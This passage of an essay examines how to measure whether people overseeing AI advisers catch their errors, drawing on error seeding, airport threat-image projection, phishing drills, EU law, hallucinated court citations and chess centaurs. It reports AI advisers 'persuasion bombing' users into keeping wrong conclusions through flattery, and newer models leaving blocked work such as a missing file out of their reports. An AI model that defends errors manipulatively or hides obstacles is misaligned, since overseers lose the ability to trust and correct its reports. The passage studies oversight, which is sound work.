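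Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors people missed. The method comes from software testing, where engineers call it error seeding. A manager hides known bugs in a program and asks testers to find all the bugs they can. If the testers find 90% of the planted bugs, the manager assumes they also found 90% of the others.

Say a minister catches 45 of 50 planted errors, and also 12 errors that her adviser made by itself. Her catch rate on the planted errors is 90%, so the estimated number of natural errors is

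12 ÷ (45 ÷ 50) = 13.3

and she has probably missed 1.3 of them. No auditor had to search the drafts she signed, although somebody does have to confirm that the 12 really were errors.

The calculation assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to catch, and the airport results are a reason to doubt this. If the minister catches natural errors only 79% of the time, as the screeners did with real items, then there were 12 ÷ 0.79 = 15.2 of them, and she missed 3.2. A difference of 11 percentage points in the catch rate has made the number of missed errors 2.4 times as large. In general,

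missed errors = caught errors × (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

where *h* is the true catch rate for natural errors. When *h* is high, the estimate depends mainly on the small quantity 1 − *h*, which is hard to measure well. Even if the two kinds of error were equally easy, a result of 45 out of 50 could come from a true catch rate anywhere between about 78% and 97%, which would put the number of missed errors between 0.4 and 3.4.

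The estimate also leaves out any kind of error that the minister never notices. If her adviser drafts ten plans that serve the finance ministry's goals instead of hers, and she signs all ten, her count of caught errors stays at 12 and the estimate stays at 13.3. If she catches no natural errors, the estimate is zero, whether the adviser made none or she missed them all. A cautious tester would therefore treat the figure as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that the planted errors were harder to catch than the natural ones.

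### Effects on the people being tested

Airports use TIP partly to counteract the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. A screener might search for years without finding a real bomb, and the fictional ones keep her in practice. This is good for passengers, but the test then helps produce the vigilance it measures.

Planting errors can raise the catch rate even if nobody becomes more attentive. The minister described earlier had a d′ of 2.5 and received 20 bad drafts in 1,000. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, she would catch only about 38% of the bad drafts under her best policy. If a tester replaces 59 of the good drafts with bad ones, and the minister knows it, her best policy is to object more readily, which raises her catch rate to about 61% without improving her judgment.

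This matters less if the test never ends. The airport inserts fictional weapons all year round, so the screeners are just as vigilant when a real weapon comes through, and the measured rate is their normal one. A minister who is audited for only a month may return to her old habits afterwards. A tester can avoid most of the problem by planting very few errors, but then has to wait years for a usable result.

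#### Recognizing the plants

Airport screeners have told researchers that they sometimes recognize TIP images because they look artificial. Buser and colleagues also point out that a screener who presses the button and learns that the software has inserted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A minister could make the same mistake if she got used to asking the tester whether a suspicious draft was "one of yours" and signing whenever the answer was no. At airports, covert tests with real items help prevent this, because screeners know that the bag may contain a threat even when the software has inserted nothing.

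When the adviser is an AI, testers can give the model a hidden instruction to include a mistake. The same model then writes both the false paragraph and the true ones, so the style doesn't give the mistake away. But a model instructed to mislead may make different mistakes from one meant to help, so people who catch the planted errors may not catch the ordinary ones.

#### Losing trust in the adviser

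Bainbridge thought that operators would stop trusting a system if someone made it fail on purpose. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They gave 577 people a diagram-generating AI and deliberately put errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so planting an obvious blunder may damage trust no more than planting a subtle mistake.

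The lowest of these error rates is still 100 times the rate in the doctor's drill. If one email in a thousand contained a planted error, most doctors would hardly notice that the AI had become worse. A tester can also tell people afterward which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the adviser for them. TIP does this within seconds. But a minister who knows that any draft might contain a planted error may still lose some trust in the adviser and start checking drafts that aren't worth her time. The tester should record her false-alarm rate and how long she takes, starting before the first drill, to see whether this happens.

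The minister may also lose trust in the people who run the drills. They must be able to alter her advice without her knowledge, and an opponent who gained that power could use it to steer her decisions. The risk is smaller if she agrees to the program in advance, which she can do without knowing the dates, and an independent auditor records every alteration.

#### Errors that get through

A fictional gun on a baggage scan can't hurt anyone, because there is no gun in the bag. An error planted in a draft can do harm, because the draft may become policy. The tester can hold back every altered draft after the minister signs it and release only the corrected version. This protects the public from the faulty order, but the minister may still act on the false information she read. If a draft understates how many patients a hospital treats, she may repeat the figure in parliament that afternoon.

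Telling her immediately prevents this, but she will probably read the next few drafts with unusual care, so the tester will learn less about her ordinary habits. If a false figure could do serious damage within hours, the tester should still tell her immediately or not plant the error.

### What phishing simulations have taught

Many organizations already run phishing simulations, in which they send their staff fake scam emails and record who clicks on the link. Hunter and colleagues use these simulations as a business model for selling reliance drills. The simulations are also the best available guide to what happens when people repeatedly fail such a test.

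*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. The university sent the fake emails to 19,341 faculty and staff, who received about ten each on average. Anyone who clicked was immediately shown a page explaining the mistake.

| Behavior | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the link | 12.5% |
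| Reported the email as suspicious | 5.6% |
| Clicked, after clicking in the previous campaign | 20.0% |
| Clicked, after not clicking in the previous campaign | 9.3% |

People didn't click on 87.5% of the scam emails, but they reported only 5.6%. In the campaigns that tracked opens, people opened only about 35% of the emails, so most of those who didn't click may never have read the message. A company can't assume they caught the scam. Likewise, if a minister leaves a bad draft unsigned on her desk, a tester can't tell whether she noticed the mistake unless she reports it.

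The last two rows show that people who had just seen the training page were more than twice as likely to click next time. Much of this difference arises because some people generally click more than others. After adjusting for that and for people's earlier behavior, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page made the next click between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely. They suggest that people may grow bolder when a click has no consequences.

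This was not a randomized trial. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't separate the effects of the click and the training, and the adjustments may have missed some differences between people. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a warning after each failure will fix the problem. The page's content seems to have mattered. Repeated clicking largely disappeared after pages that used an emotional appeal or a simple rule of thumb, or that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails, but it became slightly more common after pages that pointed out the telltale signs in the email. It was also more common when successive emails used similar tricks.

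This mainly affects the fifth step of a reliance drill, where Hunter and colleagues propose starting with a simple warning. The phishing data are a reason to test which warning works before giving it to everyone. A drill may measure over-reliance well even if the warning that follows doesn't reduce it.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes another program, which sent employees more than 13,000 fake emails over 12 months. Each employee received at most ten. To keep people from warning one another, the emails arrived at random times of the month, and no one received the same template twice. The first round went out before any mandatory training, which gave the researchers a baseline. Ten emails are far too few to judge an individual, but the combined results can show whether a whole workforce is improving.

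### What European law requires

Hunter and colleagues say one reason an organization might run reliance drills is that the EU's AI Act might require it to test for over-reliance. The relevant provision, Article 14 on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, is less demanding than that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article's full text.

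Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires a check in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

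The Act requires awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to plant errors or measure how many an overseer catches. Awareness doesn't reliably lead people to catch errors, since the students in the flight simulator still followed many wrong directives after learning about the bias.

The law also complicates testing because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, Article 14 obliges the provider to enable this awareness, while the overseers work for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't easily run secret drills in a ministry that uses its software.

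Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways an auditor could check compliance. The first is a checklist, with questions such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. It is cheap, but an organization could pass it with overseers who catch nothing. The second is to observe overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This would measure how well they catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the auditor might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changed. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by testing people only where the checklist leaves doubt. That is sensible as long as a perfect checklist score isn't enough on its own to rule out testing.

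#### The postponement

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

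| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |

A general adviser to a minister may not fall into either group, although an AI that helped her officials decide asylum claims probably would.

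The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU has officially adopted for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

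The standard on human oversight may eventually require more than the Act does. The German standards organization DIN published a draft in August 2026. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause on "Awareness of automation bias" and another on "Testing for automation bias". The second title does not specify whether a provider would have to test real overseers or whether the tests would include planted errors. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until October 7, 2026, so the wording may still change.

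*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to make sure that human reviewers contribute something meaningful. It lists these exercises among the "options to consider", not among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations. An airport screener in the EU who misses too many fictional guns must take more training, but neither the AI Act nor the ICO's guidance sets a minimum catch rate for someone who oversees an AI.

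## Errors that advisers make by themselves

A tester can wait for the adviser to make its own errors instead of planting them. Natural errors are the ones that do harm in practice, so the tester doesn't have to show that they resemble real ones. They also occur at their usual rate, and the tester doesn't need the power to secretly alter the advice the minister receives.

The bad drafts a reviewer missed are hard to find. If she sends back 12 bad drafts in a year, the bad ones she signed are archived with the good ones, so she may have caught 12 of 13 or 12 of 120. Planted errors allow an estimate of how many she missed, but the estimate assumes that they are as hard to catch as the adviser's own errors.

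People discover some missed errors later, for example when the bankrupt firm stops work on a bridge. These errors aren't representative of the rest, because people may never discover an error that hurts nobody or that nobody has a reason to look for.

### Invented cases in court filings

Public court records contain many AI errors that people missed. Language models sometimes make up court decisions, and people who don't look them up cite them to judges. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report six invented citations.

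A legal case invented by an AI adviser would make an excellent test item. Anyone can search for whether the case exists, without expertise, and the tester and the lawyer can't disagree about the standard. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts have treated citations of invented cases as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. That seems right for a single case, because two lawyers with their reputations at stake either didn't check their sources or checked them badly.

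A count of such cases is much harder to interpret. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

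The total does set a minimum: people have filed invented material at least about that often, and some of them were professionals with a lot to lose. But Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, limits the database to legal decisions and notes that the universe of fake citations is wider. A case gets in only if an AI invents something, the person filing misses it, a judge or opponent notices, and the court mentions it in a decision. So

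recorded cases = *N* × (1 − *h*) × *g* × *w*

where *N* is the number of documents in which an AI has invented something, *h* is the share that people catch before filing, *g* is the share of the remainder that a judge or opponent notices, and *w* is the share of those that lead to a decision in the database.

Only *h* is the catch rate of the people using AI, and the count can't isolate it. The count leaves out any invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing. It would also be 500 whether people prepared 5,000 such documents and caught 90% or prepared 1,000 and caught half. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters could mean that better models reduced *N*, as Charlotin suggests, but it could also mean that lawyers checked more, that judges noticed less, or that judges grew tired of writing about the problem.

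Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the 100 British entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people or companies without a lawyer (including lawyers representing themselves) and 18% to lawyers acting for others. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors, and that some entries are only suspected or disputed. People without lawyers may check less, but they may also use AI more, or lack access to the legal databases they would need to check whether a case exists.

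Even the two collectors disagree about the size of the problem. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", while Lee still considers them a significant issue. Readers can't tell from either collection who is right without also knowing how many filings people prepared with AI.

Dividing by the number of reported incidents doesn't help either. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and used three language models to label those in which people relied on an AI without adequate checking. These entries increased in number as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total. But the total also leaves out unreported incidents, and the share would rise if people stopped reporting other kinds of incident.

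### Cases with known answers

Researchers can measure how people respond to natural errors if they establish the right answer to every case, including the cases where nobody noticed a problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, estimated the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. The radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers pooled five specialists' opinions to establish the right answers.

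The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates toward the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Its help made them more accurate when it was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

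In an invented example, a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4. The AI's estimate, taken alone, would multiply them by 9. But the AI is responding to much the same shadow, so once she has seen it, the estimate should multiply the odds by only another 1.5. If she treats the estimate as independent but gives it half its weight, she multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9. Although she has given the AI too little weight, double counting the shadow leaves her with odds twice as high as they should be. In the paper's model, neglect alone would leave the AI's help beneficial, but double counting can make it harmful.

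A catch rate is hard to define for advice given as a probability. An estimate of 30% for a patient who turns out to have the disease isn't a mistake if 30 in 100 similar patients have it.

Quiz answers are easier to score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On one type of question, a team first agreed on an answer without AI help. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

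| Team's first answer | What happened next | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Team switched to a wrong AI answer | 1.7% |
| Right, and neither AI agreed | Team switched to a wrong AI answer | 12.9% |
| Wrong | Team failed to adopt a right AI answer | 3.9% |
| Wrong, but the team was confident | Team failed to adopt a right AI answer | 16.9% |
| Wrong, and one AI agreed | Team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer | 64.5% |

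The 1.7% rate makes the teams look better than they were, because in about nine out of ten of the cases behind it, at least one AI had given the same right answer as the team, so the team had little reason to switch. Neither AI agreed with the team in only 62 cases, and the teams gave up their right answer in eight of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Even 24% would be better than the rate for the physicians described earlier, who gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when a language model contradicted it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the paper bases its two headline rates on 666 and 998 cases, which add up to more than 1,440.

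The 1.7% also leaves out most of the wrong advice that the teams accepted. About half the time, a team had no answer or wasn't confident in one. In those cases, it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right only 73.4% of the time. Deferring was mostly sensible, because the teams gained far more from it than they lost. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

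### Why these people resisted more

Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers in their first experiment, which seems very different from how the quiz teams behaved. Expertise could explain part of the difference, since the quiz players were veterans and the radiologists were professionals. But it can't explain all of it, because the radiologists who read mammograms with planted wrong suggestions were professionals too, and even the most experienced of them were right less than half the time. Non-experts also waste good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public using language models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

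The quiz players also had an incentive to do well, and they soon learned whether an AI had been right. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end. This fits the earlier finding that a bonus with feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers.

Experimenters tend to plant tempting mistakes, but an AI also makes absurd ones on its own. One quiz question began with a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. People will do well on a test full of errors this obvious. But some natural errors are hard to spot, such as an invented court case that looks exactly like a real one.

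The quiz teams had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Committing first seems to have protected the experts who scored teaching videos as well, but it probably mattered less for the radiologists. In one version of their experiment, at least two weeks passed between a radiologist's readings of the same patient, to keep the earlier reading from influencing the later one.

These studies differ in all of these ways, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because automation neglect describes how people weigh advice in general, most of which may be good, while a catch rate covers only the bad advice. A radiologist who gives an AI half the weight it deserves will still move toward its estimate when that estimate is confident and wrong.

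### An adviser that argues back

In the cases so far, the adviser said nothing after giving its answer. But a minister who doubts a draft will often ask the adviser about it, and the reply can persuade the minister to accept a mistake they had caught. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants questioned the model's suggestions.

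GPT-4 typically responded to a consultant's first challenge with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, its replies used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

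An adviser can reasonably defend a right answer, but if it defends wrong answers just as strongly, it raises the minister's criterion without improving her sensitivity. Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat. For the bankrupt firm, that means checking its accounts instead of asking the adviser whether it is solvent.

Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, and newer models may respond differently to a challenge. But a tester who keeps a record of the minister's questions to the adviser can see whether she doubted a draft before the adviser talked her into signing it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, nearly all studies in this field measure whether people relied on wrong information, and few directly measure whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

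Persuasion also affects how hard it is to catch planted errors. If the adviser admits a planted mistake as soon as the person being tested asks about it, the test is easier than ordinary work with an adviser that would have defended the mistake.

### Obstacles that the adviser leaves out

An omission is harder for a minister to notice than a false statement, which she can see on the page and question. Suppose she asks which of three hospitals to close, and the adviser can't open the file on one of them. It compares the other two and recommends closing the smaller. Every sentence in its draft may be true, but the draft doesn't mention that the adviser couldn't open the third file.

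*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two new models, compares them with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

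Such omissions are especially likely to stay out of any incident record, since nobody reading the draft has a reason to look for the file. But if the system logs its actions, the log will include the failed attempt to open the file. An auditor can then compare the log with the draft without knowing anything about hospitals, a check that wasn't available for the snowbound valley road.

A tester can also remove a file, instead of planting an error, and see whether the adviser reports the gap. If it doesn't, the adviser has made the omission by itself, but the tester knows about it from the start. The tester can then see whether the minister asks why the draft covers only two hospitals. If ministers rarely ask, it makes more sense to fix the adviser, as OpenAI did with its instructions, than to train every minister to ask.

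### Judging accepted advice again, blind

To find the errors that nobody caught, a tester can draw a random sample of the drafts the minister signed and ask independent experts to decide the same cases. The experts need the original files, because if they relied on the adviser's summary they would miss anything it left out. They see neither the draft nor the minister's decision, since an expert who reads the draft first may accept a mistake for the same reason she did. They also need a record of her aims, so that they don't decide the cases according to their own.

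Unlike an estimate from planted errors, this method can uncover kinds of error that the minister never notices. If she caught *C* bad drafts and signed *A* drafts in total, and the experts find *m* bad ones in a sample of *n* that she signed, then

estimated catch rate = *C* ÷ (*C* + *A* × *m* ÷ *n*)

Consider the minister from earlier who caught 16 of 20 bad drafts and wrongly rejected 49 good ones. She signed 935 drafts, four of them bad, and her true catch rate is 80%. Even if the experts make no mistakes, a sample of 200 gives a very rough answer:

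| Bad drafts in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 100% |
| 1 | 42% | 77% |
| 2 | 17% | 63% |
| 3 | 3% | 53% |

The work is expensive. If an expert needs two hours to decide a case from the files, and two experts judge each one, 200 cases take 800 hours. That is more than the 500 hours the minister would need to check all 1,000 drafts herself, at half an hour each. With five experts per case, as in the radiology study, the work takes 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and costs $200,000 at $100 an hour. The tester must also have experts judge the 65 drafts the minister rejected, to establish which were bad, which adds about a third to the total. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Radiologists were so expensive to recruit that the researchers had each one work under all four conditions instead of hiring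 a separate group for each.

Disagreement among experts adds to the work. If they would decide differently from a sound draft 5% of the time, a sample of 200 will produce about ten false alarms and, on average, fewer than one real missed error. A second panel then has to read the disputed drafts alongside the experts' reasons and decide which advice was wrong and which was merely different. This panel does see the advice, so the tester should include some undisputed cases to keep it from assuming that every draft has a flaw.

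Pooling samples from several ministers gives a more precise average. Samples of 200 drafts from each of 20 such ministers would together contain about 17 missed errors, enough to place their average catch rate between roughly 72% and 87%. Having two experts judge each draft again would take 16,000 hours. A government that mainly fears serious mistakes can use far fewer hours by concentrating on the decisions that could do the most harm. If the minister signs 50 such orders a year, the government can eliminate sampling error by having two experts judge all of them again, which takes 200 hours in total.

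## When the adviser is better than the principal

Having experts re-judge signed drafts works only while the experts judge those cases better than the adviser does. Suppose the adviser gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right, the experts get 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 drafts, the experts will disagree with the adviser about 59 times and be wrong about 50 of those times. If the minister had signed every draft, an auditor who treated the experts' answers as correct would wrongly count about 50 of her signatures as mistakes.

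An adviser that is better than its principal weakens the test in three ways. It makes few errors, people can't see many of the ones it does make, and testers can plant only the kinds of error that people understand.

### Rare errors

Suppose the minister catches 60% of wrong drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, which gives her a respectable d′ of 1.9. Her adviser is right 99% of the time, so ten of her 1,000 drafts are wrong. She catches six of them, but she also rejects about 50 of the 990 sound drafts. If rejecting a draft means doing the opposite of what it recommends, she makes about 947 right decisions that year, compared with the 990 she would have made by signing every draft unread.

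Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *h* her catch rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. Each caught error turns a wrong decision into a right one, and this happens on a share (1 − *a*) × *h* of all drafts. Each false alarm does the reverse, on a share *a* × *f*. Overriding pays when the gains exceed the losses:

(1 − *a*) × *h* > *a* × *f*, which is the same as *h* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

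If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the principal's catch rate must be more than 99 times her false-alarm rate for her to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Her catch rate is only 12 times her false-alarm rate.

| Advice that is right | Errors she catches | Sound drafts she rejects | Right decisions, out of 1,000 | Ratio *h* ÷ *f* she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | 880 | 4 |
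| 90% | 60 | 45 | 915 | 9 |
| 95% | 30 | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| 99% | 6 | 50 | 947 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 50 | 950 | 999 |

The minister is equally skilled in every row. Her overrides help until the adviser is right about 92% of the time, and above that they do more harm than good.

The condition assumes that when she rejects wrong advice, her own decision is right. That holds for yes-or-no questions, but a minister who rejects one hospital plan still has to find a better one. If she finds one only half the time, the ratio she needs doubles to 198. The condition also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If signing a wrong draft does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, her ratio of 12 is high enough even with the 99% adviser.

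She could also object less often. But with a d′ of 1.9 and equal stakes, under her best policy she would catch only about 7% of the wrong drafts and gain roughly one right decision in every 3,000.

*Beyond AI advice* provides real figures for the condition. It pools ten sets of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake, on which the AIs were right 77% of the time. When an AI contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and right advice 66% of the time, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. In these disagreements the AI was right about 1.6 times as often as it was wrong. On average, always accepting the AI's answer would have made people right in about 62% of the disagreements instead of 52%. Results varied by task, and on some tasks people with advice did better than the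 AI alone.

#### A doubt can start an inquiry

When the minister doubts a draft, she can ask somebody to look into it instead of overriding it, just as an airport screener who sees something suspicious on an X-ray has the bag searched. Of the roughly 56 drafts she flags in a year, six are wrong, or about one in nine, compared with one in 100 among all her drafts. If each inquiry takes two hours, she spends about 19 hours for every error she flags. An auditor who investigated drafts at random would spend 200 hours per error.

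The investigators also need a lower ratio than she did, because among the drafts she flagged, sound ones outnumber wrong ones by about eight to one instead of 99 to one. Investigators who recognize 90% of the wrong drafts and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones have a ratio of 18, which exceeds the eight they need. They would correct about five errors and spoil two or three sound drafts, raising the year's right decisions from 990 to about 993. To do this, they need evidence that the minister lacked, such as a visit to the site. If they only reread the draft, they may be misled by whatever misled her.

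Rare errors also make the tester's work harder. If an adviser is right 99.9% of the time, a minister who reviews 1,000 of its drafts a year will see, on average, one natural error a year, which is far too few to estimate how often she catches them.

### Errors that people cannot see

A minister's catch rate can fall even when she is as careful as before. Say her adviser makes 20 errors a year, ten that a careful reader could see and ten that nobody in the ministry could. She catches nine of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, so her catch rate is 45%. A new version of the adviser makes only two visible errors and eight hidden ones. If she still catches 90% of the visible errors, her catch rate drops to 18%.

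Errors could plausibly disappear in this order, though they need not. Users complain about the mistakes they notice, so developers hear more about those.

In mathematics, AI already produces work that nobody could check by reading it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 200 days. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so nobody has to read it all, but the minister has no such program for checking hospital plans.

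Better tools can expose hidden errors later. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports that he ran his cherished old games through modern chess engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. A future adviser might find errors in the draft orders a minister signed this year, which would help a tester score her but would come too late to stop the orders.

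### Errors that nobody can plant

To plant an error, a tester has to know that the altered draft is wrong and be able to prove it if the minister objects. Planted errors are therefore ones that humans can understand, even when the adviser's own errors are not. A minister might then catch 90% of the planted errors and almost none of the adviser's own. Her score would show that she reads her drafts attentively, but not how well she judges the hardest cases.

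Estimates of missed errors based on planted ones are also far too low. For the new adviser in the last example, the estimate would be two errors instead of ten.

A minister who misses obvious planted errors probably isn't reading the advice, however clever her adviser is. Failing the test is therefore still strong evidence against her, even as passing it counts for less and less.

Testers can partly overcome this limit by using old cases whose outcomes they know. A tester can see that a traffic forecast from ten years ago was too high without understanding why. The minister can then review the original advice, mixed with forecasts that proved accurate. But good advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, and the cases have to be obscure enough that she doesn't remember how they ended.

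### Chess players and their engines

Chess players have had advisers better than themselves for decades. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets its players consult engines, so the player is the principal and the engine is the adviser. A player with an engine is far stronger than the same player without one. But Ciancarini and Pareschi point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) that improving human performance doesn't establish that the pair has achieved something neither could alone. To learn whether the player's overrides add anything, one has to compare the pair with the engine by itself.

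For some years, human-machine teams played better chess than programs alone, although the programs were already stronger than any human. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and teams, in which teams consistently took first place. Edwards gives an example of how a person could contribute, from one of his own games. The engines of the time favored castling because that line left White a pawn ahead, but it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a winnable endgame, and won.

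Edwards writes that engines built on neural networks then changed everything. The last two completed world finals, each with 17 players, support his claim. The figures come from a chess.com post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, and from the federation's records, which Tani (2025) summarizes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

| | 32nd final (2020–2022) | 33rd final (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
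| Games | 136 | 136 |
| Draws | 119 | 126 |
| Wins against a player who withdrew or died | 13 | 10 |
| Other wins | 4 | 0 |

*080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a titled correspondence player, examines the four other wins. One player had resigned a level position, two had made one-move blunders, and only one game was a real win. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against the player who withdrew and the other, he says, because of a clerical error. In the next final, all 120 games between the 16 remaining players were draws, and ten players shared the title.

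These results don't prove that human overrides are worthless. If a sound position is a draw whatever anyone does, even a brilliant override can't win it. A finer scoring system might reveal more, and readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* have discussed one that awards points 3–1 in a draw when one side is ahead in material. No one records how often the players overruled their engines. But a bad override can still lose a game, and hardly anybody lost, so the players must have either followed their engines closely or departed from them only where it made no difference.

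The blogger thinks a human with an engine might be very slightly stronger than the engine alone, provided the human is "sensible enough not to overrule it in critical positions." The blogger would expect a draw against a near-beginner with the same engine. Edwards thinks people can help a little by steering the game toward positions that suit long maneuvers. He tried this in the final and drew after 119 moves. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he warned that human prejudice is now a liability and that playing his own favorite defense risks a loss.

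In simulations, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a chess engine with a program that imitates strong amateur players, and had a "manager" program choose between them whenever they disagreed on a move. When the partners were about equally strong, a manager with chess expertise raised the team's average score to as much as 0.50 points per game, compared with 0.40 for the better partner alone. As the researchers substituted stronger engines, the benefit shrank and then disappeared.

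They also tried a manager that could look ahead using the opponent's actual program, which no real player could do. This manager beat the engine alone even when the engine was much stronger than its partner, and it rarely chose the humanlike move. So a few useful overrides still existed, but the managers without this foresight failed to distinguish them from harmful ones. The partner simulated an amateur, so this doesn't settle the matter for the best players, such as a world finalist.

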